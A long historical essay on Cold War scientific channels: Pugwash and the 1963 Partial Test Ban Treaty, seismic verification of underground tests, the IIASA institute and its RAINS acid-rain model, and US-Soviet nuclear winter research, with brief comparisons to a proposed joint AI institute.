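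Informal contacts made the quarrel worse. In the autumn of 1962 the chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, and Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, each discussed the number of inspections with Soviet counterparts. Khrushchev came away believing that the Americans would settle for three or four, but Dean denied offering any such figure. Khrushchev had already persuaded his colleagues to accept three, so he felt cheated when Washington asked for eight, and his offer lapsed. People in unofficial talks can mention a number without committing anyone to it, but a listener may still take it for a promise.

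Khrushchev then settled for less, and on 2 July 1963 he proposed a ban that left out underground tests, as Eisenhower had in 1959 and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had in 1962. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in under two weeks, and the three powers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, as well as any explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the country's borders. Each side could check compliance from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no posts, boxes or inspectors.

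Underground tests stayed legal because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections and because the weapons laboratories in both countries wanted to keep testing. Over the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union carried out about 1,300 tests underground and about 430 elsewhere.

### Scientists under instruction

The Soviet government used the conferences for propaganda from the start. In the summer of 1957 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, advised the Communist Party to take advantage of the scientists' movement. The party ordered extensive press coverage of Pugwash, and within weeks 198 Soviet scientists had signed a statement supporting Moscow's latest proposal, a pause in testing without inspections. The Soviet delegation's interpreter also worked for the KGB.

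Soviet delegates to the second Pugwash conference, in 1958, received twelve pages of instructions. Those going to the 1959 conference in Baden, Austria, were told to refute Western objections about the control of underground and high-altitude tests. Moscow had already decided the answers to questions that the scientists were supposed to settle by evidence.

Kraft and Sachse describe how communist governments briefed their delegates before each conference and debriefed them afterwards. This control also helped the channel, an effect the political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls the "paradox of state strength". Western scientists could criticise their governments freely but struggled to reach them, while the leading Soviet delegates had direct access to the Kremlin.

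The chemist Aleksandr Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, used that access in 1959. The Hungarian-American physicist Leo Szilard had written a paper defending the "balance of terror", the idea that each side is safer if both can destroy the other. This contradicted the official Soviet policy of complete disarmament. Topchiev sent the paper to the party's Central Committee, denounced it as cynical and advised against publishing it. His superiors still received an American's argument for nuclear deterrence, and denouncing it had probably made it safer for him to send.

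The Soviet physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov thought the drawbacks of this arrangement outweighed its benefits. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a July 2026 conference paper, interprets his 1975 and 1982 letters to the conferences as a critique of Soviet science diplomacy and of the limits of the East-West dialogue. The 1982 letter never reached the anniversary meeting in Canada he wrote it for.

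American critics also attacked Pugwash. Senator Thomas Dodd, who led the attack, called the meetings "communist conclaves" and portrayed the American participants as unwitting dupes. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Pugwash conferences* (1961) is a 139-page staff analysis for the subcommittee on internal security. Its sequel, *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964), reviewed Soviet attempts to influence the conferences' work on disarmament.

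The organisers replied that Pugwash was politically neutral, and tried to prove it. According to Kraft and Sachse, the organisers invited Western scientists from both left and right, including some with government connections. The American group broke with Eaton, whose public friendship with Khrushchev had become an embarrassment, and turned down his money. Other funders were also wary of Pugwash, so the group was constantly short of cash.

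The archives have since confirmed much of what Dodd's staff said about Soviet intentions, but it does not follow that the Americans were dupes, as the staff concluded. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, note that Soviet hawks accused Pugwash of serving Western imperialism, and that American delegates at times kept in close touch with the White House. The State Department also tried to limit the delegates, and in the early 1960s it forbade some government advisers to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. Both governments tried to steer the channel, which suggests that both found it useful. But the reply didn't protect the American group, and President Johnson's administration cut its ties with the Pugwash scientists within a few years of the treaty.

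### Who deserves credit for the treaty?

Pugwash and its supporters credit the conferences with a major role in the 1963 test ban treaty. *What is Pugwash?*, a page by ISYP, the movement's student and young professional organisation, describes the early conferences as formative for that treaty and several others. Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, says that Pugwash can claim to have been instrumental in the agreement, and credits Rotblat personally. Rotblat was a Polish-born British physicist who ran the conferences for many years and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them.

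Peace and Health Blog's *From the partial test ban treaty to a nuclear weapons free world* (2023) instead gives the credit to Norman Cousins, editor of the Saturday Review. In its account, Cousins travelled between Kennedy and Khrushchev from late 1962, calmed Khrushchev's suspicions, and persuaded Kennedy to give a conciliatory speech, which he helped to write. Talks began in Moscow the month after the speech. Like the Pugwash scientists, Cousins was an unofficial contact, but he brought no technical expertise and discussed the leaders' opinions of each other.

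Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that in 1962 he also urged the minister in charge of the Soviet bomb programme to revive the idea of a partial ban. This was an internal appeal in which no foreign scientist took part.

Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* (1999) is still the most thorough case that scientists influenced Soviet policy, and it draws on Moscow archives that had only recently opened. Evangelista and colleagues consider a 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, head of the Soviet Pugwash group, particularly valuable. Historians have to read it carefully, though, because Millionshchikov wrote it to justify continued government support and so had good reason to exaggerate what the group had achieved.

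A literature review funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation looking for lessons about giving, considered the evidence that Pugwash played a key role in the 1963 treaty relatively strong (introduced by Karnofsky, 2019, in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*). There is also a good case for its role in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Soviet scientists at first rejected the idea that such defences were dangerous, and American scientists worked hard at Pugwash meetings to persuade them.

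Kraft and Sachse are more cautious about Pugwash's influence. Participants avoided putting sensitive matters on paper, many government files remain secret, and it is unclear whether a dinner remark that later reaches a minister counts as influence. They suggest treating Pugwash's long life as a "barometer of its usefulness", but that is too generous, since an organisation can also last because nobody objects to it.

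The record of 1960 to 1962 is better evidence. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, and Pugwash still met in Moscow that winter. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, nearly three weeks after construction of the Berlin Wall began, and the scientists met in Vermont that month in a bleak mood. A year later they produced the black-box proposal. The channel meets the test for durability because it carried technical content through several serious crises.

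The proposal is also the clearest evidence of the scientists' influence, since Khrushchev's letter mentioned automatic stations three months later. But the stations were meant for a complete ban, and the governments signed a treaty that didn't need them. The scientists probably did more to keep the complete ban under discussion than to bring about the partial one.

### Seismometers at the test sites

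The inspection problem returned with a new treaty in 1974, when the two superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit. The evidence was seismic, and whether it showed a violation depended on geology.

Seismologists estimate a bomb's yield from its magnitude, which is a logarithmic measure of the shaking. For the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, they later settled on roughly

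magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

For much of the Nevada site, the formula is nearer to

magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

A 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.08. The Nevada formula converts that magnitude to about 460 kilotons, three times the legal limit, because the hot ground under Nevada absorbs seismic waves, while the old, cold rock under Kazakhstan transmits them well. American analysts knew they had to correct for this but disagreed about how much, and they had few measurements from the Soviet side.

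In May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismic stations near both countries' nuclear test sites. Private donors paid for the American share. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist close to the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, arranged it on the Soviet side. Velikhov also took part in the scientists' talks on nuclear winter. By July, American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the Soviet test site. The Soviet government had refused to let foreigners do this for nearly thirty years.

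The Soviet Union was not testing at the time, so the stations recorded earthquakes, background noise and, in 1987, chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons. These recordings showed that the region was very quiet and that its rock carried seismic waves well, so nearby stations could detect very small explosions. The arrangement continued even after the KGB arrested the American journalist Nicholas Daniloff in August 1986. But when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in February 1987, it made the Americans switch off their instruments during the tests.

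The governments went further in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. American specialists measured a Soviet nuclear test in Kazakhstan, and Soviet specialists measured an American one in Nevada. The American government distrusted seismic estimates and preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole close to the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface measure how fast the cable shortens, which gives the speed of the shock and hence the yield. The experiment also let seismologists check their own estimates against the yields both sides had measured directly. The two governments agreed on detailed rules for verification in 1990, and the treaty of 1974 came into force that December.

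### Did the shared danger matter, or the measurable question?

Pugwash participants shared a fear of nuclear war whatever subject they discussed, but some subjects produced far more than others. The conferences mostly produced declarations that Moscow could publish when they discussed general and complete disarmament, but their work on seismology produced a device that the Soviet leader was willing to offer. Governments could use answers about detecting tests, and scientists could give them without being asked to betray their country's position.

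The 1988 experiment also suggests that rivals can exchange data without appeals to humanity. Many of the American officials behind it suspected the Soviet Union of cheating and wanted a better way to detect it. They framed the exchange as a security matter, and it was more intrusive than any Pugwash had arranged.

However, the experts had disagreed in 1959 despite having measurements, and the physics was just as objective then. The difference in 1986 was that Gorbachev both wanted a test ban and was prepared to let foreigners in. Khrushchev had wanted a ban too, but he feared inspectors more. In both decades scientists could make verification less burdensome, but a leader still had to accept the burden that remained.

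The shared danger mattered most in deciding which tests to ban. Parents in Moscow and Chicago could both worry about radioactive fallout in their children's milk, and the 1963 treaty removed nearly all of that fallout. Once the tests had moved underground, public alarm faded, and so did the pressure for a complete ban. A treaty against all nuclear tests didn't open for signature until 1996.

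## IIASA, the East-West institute for applied systems analysis

The founders of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) agreed to leave out nuclear weapons, the subject the Pugwash scientists met to discuss. Since 1972, researchers from both sides of the Cold War divide have worked at the institute in Laxenburg, near Vienna, on problems such as energy, water and pollution. Their shared method, systems analysis, uses mathematical models to compare ways of running something large and complicated, such as a power grid or a city's hospitals. IIASA is a useful comparison because its founders did not claim that a catastrophe was near, and it is still open.

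### Why both governments wanted it

The idea for IIASA came from President Johnson's White House in 1966. The fullest account is McDonald's *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (1998). McDonald worked at the institute and relied mainly on American documents. Johnson's advisers expected Soviet power to eventually break up or mellow, and hoped "bridge-building" would make this safer or quicker. One early suggestion was a school where Eastern Europeans would learn Western farming and management. Johnson gave the project to McGeorge Bundy, his former national security adviser, who by then ran the Ford Foundation. Bundy's Soviet counterpart was Jermen Gvishiani, a senior science official and the son-in-law of the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin.

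Bundy toured European capitals in 1967 and circulated a report that recommended the institute solely for its research. Neither the report nor the American press release at the founding in 1972 mentioned bridge-building, but officials in Washington privately told the New York Times that they hoped the institute would help to liberalise the communist countries. They were using the research for a political end, although the common problems were real. Moscow, for its part, wanted Western management and forecasting techniques, and it wanted East Germany to sit beside West Germany as an equal member.

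These aims did little harm because they fitted together. Influential people in both countries thought that the Americans could teach the Soviets about managing large enterprises, and that everyone would gain if they did. Knowledge transfer that would normally count as leakage was part of the institute's purpose, so K, the harm from leakage in the sharing model, was low.

### Academies, vetoes and an unlocked office

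IIASA's members were scientific academies and similar bodies. This let East and West Germans join before their governments had recognised each other, and it largely kept the Soviet foreign ministry out of the negotiations. Tension over Berlin had already led the Soviet, Polish and East German delegates to stay away from a planning conference in England in June 1968. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia two months later had no visible effect on the talks.

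The planners agreed that a council decision would need the support of three-quarters of the founding members. There were twelve founders, seven from the West (counting Japan) and five from the Soviet bloc, so neither side could reach nine alone. The United States and the Soviet Union each paid a third of the dues, and the other members divided the rest. An American would be director and a Soviet would chair the council. Gvishiani himself proposed English as the only official language.

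It was mainly the Soviets who wanted a neutral host. The Americans preferred London or Paris because the researchers they hoped to recruit ranked Vienna very low. France offered Fontainebleau but withdrew the offer as the estimated cost of renovation rose. Matching Austria's tax privileges in France would also have required a treaty between governments, and neither Washington nor Bonn would sign one that included East Germany. Austria's site was cheaper and needed no such treaty.

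The negotiators agreed very early to leave out military subjects. Howard Raiffa, a Harvard decision theorist and the first director, also refused to allow confidential research. He suspected that some staff worked for intelligence agencies, but he tolerated them and never locked his office. In 1974 the council rejected even a summer exercise on the economics of deep-sea mining because it was too close to the official talks on the law of the sea.

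### RAINS, a model that diplomats could use

Ten years later the institute was working directly on an international negotiation. Sulphur dioxide from power stations and smelters can travel hundreds of kilometres before it falls as acid rain, which damages lakes and forests. In 1979 countries on both sides of the Iron Curtain signed a convention on cross-border air pollution. A 1985 protocol committed its parties to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 percent from the 1980 level by 1993. Parties could instead cut the amount that crossed their borders. This option suited the Soviet Union, which was reluctant to reveal where its emissions came from.

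A uniform cut is easy to understand, but it takes no account of where the sulphur lands or what it costs to remove. In the mid-1980s an IIASA team under the Dutch researcher Leen Hordijk built a computer model called RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation) to deal with both. The model estimated each country's emissions from its use of coal, oil and other fuels. It then calculated how much sulphur fell on each square of a map of Europe:

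sulphur falling on a square = background + (share from country 1 × emissions of country 1) + (share from country 2 × emissions of country 2) + …

The shares came from a European monitoring programme that used weather records to trace where the pollution went. Finally, the model compared the result with the square's critical load, the most sulphur that its soils and lakes could receive without long-term harm.

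Suppose a forest receives 30 tonnes of sulphur a year more than its critical load. Country A, just upwind, deposits 4 percent of its emissions there and can remove a tonne for $600. Country B, farther away, deposits 1 percent there and can remove a tonne for $300. To protect the forest, A alone would have to remove 750 tonnes at a cost of $450,000, or B alone would have to remove 3,000 tonnes at a cost of $900,000. Cutting in A is therefore cheaper, although each tonne costs twice as much to remove. RAINS solved this problem for all the squares and countries at once, with costs that rose as each country used up its cheaper options.

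Negotiators used RAINS and two other models to prepare a second sulphur protocol. Even the best available technology could not bring every grid square below its critical load, so they aimed to cut the excess by 60 percent and asked for the cheapest way to do it. The protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994, set a different limit for each country. By 2000 Germany was to emit 83 percent less than in 1980 and Russia 38 percent less. The delegates still bargained, and Britain got until 2010 to complete its 80 percent cut.

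This is close to what Haas's theory of epistemic communities predicts, since a shared account of cause and effect changed what governments thought they should do. But the Soviet Union no longer existed by then, Russia never ratified the protocol, and the United States didn't sign it. RAINS is therefore good evidence that a joint scientific body can make a technical answer acceptable to many governments, but much weaker evidence about rivals in a crisis. IIASA and Beihang University are now developing a version of its successor, GAINS, for Chinese air pollution.

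### Washington pulls out

The crisis came in 1981, when a British magazine alleged that Arkady Belozerov, the Soviet official who handled the institute's external relations, had taken part in spying on North Sea oil exploration. Belozerov denied it but resigned at once and went home. In December the Polish government, under Soviet pressure, imposed martial law.

The Reagan administration had already tried to end American funding for budgetary reasons. Congress restored the money for 1982, and the administration cut it again, now citing national security as well. The National Academy of Sciences, the American member, reviewed the classified evidence and still wanted to stay. On 20 March 1982 Reagan explained the decision to the Austrian chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, in a letter held in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *International Institute for Applied System Analysis* folder. He wrote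 that the Soviet bloc had used IIASA to reach Western scientists, techniques and data banks "without providing anything comparable in return", and also cited the spying case and the oppression in Poland.

The complaint about unequal exchange was probably fair, but the exchange had been unequal from the start. Johnson's advisers had wanted the Soviets to learn Western methods, while Reagan's saw that learning as a loss. K had risen because US policy towards Moscow had changed, though the work at Laxenburg was much the same.

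Raiffa thought spies would find nothing secret at IIASA because it kept no secrets, but some in Washington saw its openness as a risk. In 1986, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research, wanted to give IIASA $500,000. An intelligence assessment warned that the Soviets might gain access to supercomputers and to modelling work with military uses, and that the institute's organisation made it impossible to keep them out. The only gain it identified for the United States was in theoretical mathematics, where Soviet scientists were strong. The National Security Council rejected the grant the following year.

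The extent of the spying is still in dispute. According to McDonald, some people who know the classified record say it fully justified the withdrawal, while others call it an embarrassment to the American intelligence services.

### The American Academy steps in

The National Academy left at the end of 1982. Because the members weren't governments, another American body could take its place without a change of policy in Washington. Raiffa approached the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society near Boston, which became the American member on 1 January 1983. That year it raised $1.15 million, or 57 percent of the American dues. The Soviet member paid $1.92 million, the same as the year before.

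Britain's Royal Society left too, and Britain remained outside for years. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows wrote at the time that Reagan had persuaded Margaret Thatcher to end British participation. The Soviet Union also nearly withdrew. Kosygin had died in 1980, and officials in Moscow saw no reason to pay when Washington didn't. They had already decided to leave when Gvishiani won over the new head of the science committee, who in turn persuaded Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, that the country should stay in.

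Research continued throughout. James Vaupel, an American demographer, and Anatoli Yashin, a Russian mathematician, met at the institute in 1981 and wrote at least thirteen papers together there. In 1983 Soviet scholars at an IIASA conference began to publicly discuss the ideas of Nikolai Kondratieff, an economist whose work Stalin had condemned. The channel therefore meets the test for durability, though with less American money and fewer Western members. By 1987 the United States was paying about half of what it owed, and most Eastern European members had reduced their hard-currency payments to match.

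In 1989 the American Academy told the federal government that it would give up its IIASA membership unless federal funding resumed. An interagency meeting that November found no remaining security reason to stay out, and in December President George H. W. Bush decided that the government would take part. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*, full federal funding returned in 1992, and the National Academies took back the membership in 2003.

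### Russia, Ukraine and the United States since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, ALLEA, the federation of European academies, suspended its Russian and Belarusian members, while IIASA kept both the Russian and the Ukrainian academy as members. IIASA's director general, Albert van Jaarsveld, condemned the invasion but signed a letter in *Nature* arguing that the West should end work with military implications and keep its other ties to Russian science. The letter, described in IIASA's *Pleas for peace*, warned that an institution that stops being a neutral broker can never recover that position.

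Both academies were still members at the end of 2025, and Russians were among the largest national groups on the staff, according to IIASA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). That year the institute also published a study of social distancing in Moscow and St Petersburg based on data from the Russian internet company Yandex. Membership doesn't prove that Russian institutes still do research with Western ones through IIASA, and it is hard to tell from outside how much they do.

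Funding is a more immediate concern. Members' contributions fell from €11.4 million in 2024 to €8.9 million in 2025, and the institute's managers rate disruption from outside political and financial decisions as its greatest risk. China has promised to double its contribution from 2026.

The United States is still a member in 2026 and supports the institute through a five-year grant, although, as Inside Climate News' *What Top Climate Scientists Think of Trump's Treaty Withdrawals* reports, it has withdrawn from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. In 1982 the government could withdraw its money but couldn't end American membership, because a private academy held it. According to IIASA's *United States of America* page, the American member is now the NSF, so a federal agency both pays and holds the membership. A private body could still offer to take over, but only after the United States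 had left.

### Would a greater danger have helped?

The Reagan administration's objections to IIASA concerned money, reciprocity, spying and Poland. Nobody in the administration disputed that pollution and energy shortages were shared problems. If scientists had persuaded Reagan that an environmental catastrophe was near, B, the benefit of a joint solution, would have risen, but all of those objections would have remained. He could also have paid for the same research elsewhere, as he told Kreisky he preferred to do.

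A shared danger did help later. In 1989 Bush's advisers wanted international centres for climate change research, and IIASA was an obvious candidate. By then the Berlin Wall was coming down, and few Pentagon officials still objected. Climate change gave Washington a reason to return after the rivalry had eased, which fits Sears's view that the balance between rivals determines which framing prevails.

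The American contribution to IIASA was only about $2.3 million a year, so the United States could punish Moscow by cutting it at little loss to itself, and private donors could replace about half of the money. A joint AI institute like those some people now propose would be harder to rescue if it needed large computers and access to frontier models. It would also face stronger objections, since American intelligence officials worried about Soviet access to computers even at an institute that studied forests and ageing populations.

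Low stakes may also have limited IIASA's influence. McDonald finds little evidence that what individual researchers learned about the other side systematically reached policymakers. The RAINS model did reach policymakers, because negotiators already had a treaty to write and needed to know how much each country should cut its emissions.

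## Nuclear winter research and its political uses

Nuclear winter research dealt with nuclear war, a subject IIASA avoided. From 1983, American and Soviet scientists studied how smoke from burning cities could block the sun and ruin harvests in both countries. Even a country that destroyed its rival without being hit might starve. If a shared danger alone can keep rival scientists working together, this one should have done so.

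### From burning cities to failed harvests

The heat of a nuclear explosion over a city starts fires, and broken gas lines and short circuits then start more. Burning oil, plastics and asphalt give off especially black smoke. Updrafts from the largest fires can carry soot 10 to 15 kilometres up within minutes. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes soot out within days or weeks. The stratosphere above is dry, so soot that reaches it can stay for a year or more. Soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which rises and carries the soot higher.

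The light that gets through a layer of soot falls exponentially with the amount of soot overhead:

share of light remaining = e^(−a × m)

Here m is the soot above each square metre of ground, in grams, and a is the area of sunlight that one gram absorbs, roughly 7.5 square metres for fresh soot. SCOPE's *Executive Summary*, from an international committee of environmental scientists, assumes about 30 million tonnes of soot. Spread evenly between 30 and 60 degrees north, that is about a third of a gram per square metre. The formula gives e^(−2.4), or 9 percent of normal light, which agrees with SCOPE's estimate that at least 90 percent would be lost.

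Without sunlight, land cools within days, while the oceans cool much more slowly because they store more heat. Rain also fails because a cold surface under a warm layer of smoke keeps air from rising to form rain clouds. A short cold spell at the wrong time can kill a summer crop. Countries far from the fighting would lose harvests too.

### The first estimates and the "nuclear autumn"

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks showed that fires in a nuclear war could produce enormous amounts of smoke. A group of American scientists had been studying dust storms on Mars and volcanic dust on Earth. Carl Sagan (1983), an astronomer in the group, wrote that their calculations of volcanic cooling agreed well with measurements. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan then applied the group's method to nuclear war and published *Nuclear winter* (1983) in *Science*.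 Scientists call the paper TTAPS, after the authors' initials.

The main scenario in "Nuclear Winter: Global Consequences of Multiple Nuclear Explosions" (1983) was a 5,000-megaton war that put 225 million tons of smoke into the air. In the model, light fell to a few percent of normal, land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25°C, and recovery took about a year. A 100-megaton war aimed entirely at cities also caused severe cooling, though under different assumptions about smoke. The model treated the whole hemisphere as a single column of air without oceans, and the team acknowledged that real oceans would make the cooling milder.

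Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgi Stenchikov, of the Soviet Academy of Sciences' Computing Centre in Moscow, soon put the smoke into a three-dimensional model with continents, seas and winds. Each grid box measured 12 degrees of latitude by 15 of longitude, or about 1,300 by 1,700 kilometres at the equator. The model showed temperatures falling by tens of degrees over the northern continents. It also showed the heated smoke layer melting snow and glaciers on high mountains, a result other scientists doubted.

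Leon Goure, an analyst working for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, traced the Soviet model to an American one from 1971 and its smoke figures to Crutzen, Birks and TTAPS. In *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis* (1985), Goure reported that Turco had called the Soviet study "crude and seriously flawed". The study was nevertheless the first three-dimensional test of the nuclear winter hypothesis, and in 1984 the Moscow team let winds move the smoke, which earlier studies had held in place.

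SCOPE's project on nuclear war, ENUWAR, brought the two sides together. Crutzen, MacCracken and Shapiro (1986), in *SCOPE 28-I*, list two Soviet scientists among their collaborators, Aleksandrov and the atmospheric physicist Georgi Golitsyn. The project deliberately avoided worst cases. For a war of about 6,000 megatons between spring and early autumn, it expected land under dense smoke to become 20 to 40°C colder than normal within days. The first effects of a winter war would be much smaller. Soot that reached the upper atmosphere could cool the whole planet by several degrees for months or years.

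Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, revised the forecast of nuclear winter in *Foreign Affairs* in 1986. Their three-dimensional model included the warmth of the oceans and rain that removed some of the smoke. It showed cooling closer to autumn than to winter, and critics took up the phrase "nuclear autumn". Such cooling in July would still destroy crops. *Environment* reported that by 1988 newer models again showed summer temperature drops of 15 to 30°C in some regions, lasting days to weeks.

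Modern climate models mostly agree on the effects of a given amount of soot. In two models that SciTechDaily describes, a large nuclear war lowers the global average temperature by more than 8°C. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026) review the effects on food in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*. If a war between India and Pakistan put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans would fall by about 12 percent in the first year. If a war between the United States and Russia put 150 million tonnes there, about 6 billion people could die of famine, assuming that trade stops and each country concentrates its food on the people it can keep fully fed.

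The weak point in nuclear winter estimates is the first step, because nobody knows how much of a modern city would burn after a nuclear attack or how much of the soot would rise too high for rain to wash it out. Seismologists could check their estimates by measuring real explosions, but nuclear winter researchers cannot burn a city to measure its smoke.

### Supercomputers for one side, little data for the other

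Aleksandrov could do this work because of an exchange that began before the idea of nuclear winter existed. The two governments had signed agreements on climate research in 1972, and in 1978 he arrived in Oregon to study a simple global climate model. He then ran a model on a Cray supercomputer in Colorado. According to Revkin's *The Curious Case of Vladimir Alexandrov*, a run took six minutes there and would have taken 48 hours on his computer in Moscow. He used more than 120 hours of computer time. The Pentagon worried that he could have worked on bomb design or code breaking, although the scientists who supervised him saw only climate runs.

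In April 1983 he was the only Soviet scientist at the closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the TTAPS team presented its results. In August he showed his own simulation at a conference in Sicily.

American scientists got much less in return. The Soviet Union had records from its nuclear tests before 1963 and from very large fires, which might have reduced the uncertainty about smoke. The Americans asked for these records several times without success. Sagan also asked for the war scenarios that Soviet scientists thought likely, and got no answer. When Goure asked Evgeny Velikhov, who led the Soviet effort, why his side supplied no data of its own, Velikhov replied, "we use your data, we just interpret it our way".

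In the sharing model, the harm from leakage (K) was high for the resources that mattered most. Soviet test records could reveal military secrets, and American officials saw computing time as a military asset. Scientists could easily exchange published models and estimates, but these weren't enough to determine how much smoke a nuclear war would produce.

### What Moscow and Washington did with the finding

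In May 1983 a conference in Moscow founded the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Threat of Nuclear War, chaired by Velikhov. The speakers said little about climate, but nuclear winter soon became one of the Soviet peace campaign's best arguments. Aleksandrov spoke in the US Senate building, joined a delegation that reported to the Pope at the Vatican, and appeared on American television with Sagan. When new research suggested milder effects, he kept citing the early figures in public.

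*The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a CIA assessment that was secret at the time, concluded that the Soviet campaign mainly targeted foreign scientists. Moscow hoped these scientists would persuade Western voters, and eventually their leaders, that the United States had too many weapons. Soviet scientists admitted in private that large uncertainties remained.

The campaign also limited the science. The CIA thought Moscow was unlikely to agree to joint research because its public position was that nuclear winter had been proved. Goure found no published Soviet criticism of either TTAPS or Aleksandrov's model. Treating nuclear winter as a shared risk had become official policy, so a study that found a smaller danger would have embarrassed the government.

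American scientists had political aims too. Sagan argued in *Foreign Affairs* for cutting the world's arsenals to a small percentage of their size. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) criticised Sagan's group for publicising its conclusions before its paper appeared in *Science*.

The Reagan administration drew the opposite lesson. Defence Secretary Weinberger (1985) told Congress in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* that scientists roughly understood the process but could not predict how large its effects would be. In one comparison, a Pentagon contractor's estimate of smoke from wildfires was 30 to almost 300 times lower than the TTAPS figure. This difference affects the main conclusion less than it appears to, because SCOPE considered wildfires much less important than burning cities.

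Weinberger then used nuclear winter to defend existing policy. In his view, it made preventing nuclear war more important, and that meant keeping a strong deterrent. He said new missiles were more accurate, so they could carry smaller warheads and start fewer fires, and a freeze on new weapons would stop this improvement. Missile defence could destroy warheads before they exploded, and he argued that even a partial defence might protect the climate better than any arms cuts Moscow was likely to accept.

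Weinberger also complained that useful technical work had flowed "almost all one-way" and that Soviet scientists in this field were hard to tell from propagandists. Chinese critics raise a similar suspicion when they call Western concern about AI safety a cover for containment. Weinberger's complaint had some basis, since the Soviet side had withheld data, but he too was using an uncertain finding to support weapons his department already wanted.

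### A disappearance in Madrid

At the end of March 1985, Aleksandrov flew to Spain to address a conference of towns that had banned nuclear weapons. Revkin, who interviewed witnesses for a 1986 magazine article, reports that Aleksandrov began drinking heavily after half an hour at the Soviet embassy in Madrid. On 31 March, two drivers took him back to the embassy from Córdoba. One of the conference organisers first told Revkin that Aleksandrov had tried to get out of the moving car and then run away from the embassy, but she later gave a milder version. Staff at a nearby hotel said he was drunk when he left there late that night. His family and colleagues never heard from him again.

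Soviet agents may have killed or abducted him, perhaps because they feared he would defect. A Washington Times columnist, citing anonymous sources, claimed that he had defected and was talking to the CIA. Others suspect a random crime or a breakdown. No public evidence establishes what happened, and his work on nuclear winter may have been unrelated.

He was under pressure. His American visa that January had barred him from using supercomputers, Weinberger's report had attacked his model by name, and his wife was seriously ill. American colleagues learned in May that he was missing and agreed to keep the news quiet in case he was in hiding. Scientific organisations made no formal appeal, and some scientists told Revkin that they feared harming the exchange.

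### Did the KGB promote the theory or invent it?

The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *The Kremlin's pipe dream* says that a KGB disinformation campaign started the nuclear winter debate to keep American Pershing II missiles out of Europe. Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, made a similar claim in a 2008 book. Ridley quotes the writer Rupert Darwall, who says those who spread the theory were dupes in an operation "scripted by the KGB".

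The evidence shows that the Soviet government promoted the idea of nuclear winter, but it points to a Western origin. Crutzen worked in West Germany and Birks in Colorado, and TTAPS grew out of research on Mars and volcanoes. The CIA concluded that Soviet research came "almost entirely" from American ideas, data and models. Although both the CIA and Goure wanted to expose Soviet manipulation, neither suggested that Moscow had invented the theory.

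Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, also reached similar results before TTAPS was published. In August 1983, they estimated that a large nuclear war could cut light in the Northern Hemisphere by 90 percent or more and cool continental land by up to 30°C. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), a reprinted National Security Archive text, describes their internal study. Edward Teller, the laboratory's founder and a leading advocate of missile defence, wanted to refute the theory but conceded that he could not rule it out.

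### The exchange, the arsenals and the finding

The scientific channel meets the test for durability. Scientists used it for technical work in the autumn of 1983, after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner and while the United States was preparing to deploy missiles in Europe. It also survived Aleksandrov's disappearance. *Numerical modeling of nuclear winter* (Ganopol'skii and Stenchikov, 1987) extended the Moscow research to the cooling of the upper ocean. In March 1988, about 40 Soviet and 17 American scientists attended a SCOPE-ENUWAR workshop in Moscow. Stenchikov was still publishing with an American colleague, Alan Robock, in 2007.

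The shared danger was one reason the American and Soviet scientists met, but the 1972 agreements and an international committee had already given them a way to do so. Moscow also valued the publicity. Washington tolerated the meetings but restricted Soviet access to the computers, and in 1986 the Reagan administration sought new limits on that access, according to the Pulitzer Center.

Robock and colleagues go further and say that the finding helped persuade Reagan and Gorbachev to end the arms race. Retro Report includes a clip from February 1985 in which Reagan mentions nuclear winter while explaining why nobody would win a nuclear war. Gorbachev told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard in 2000 that the Russian and American models had been a great stimulus to act.

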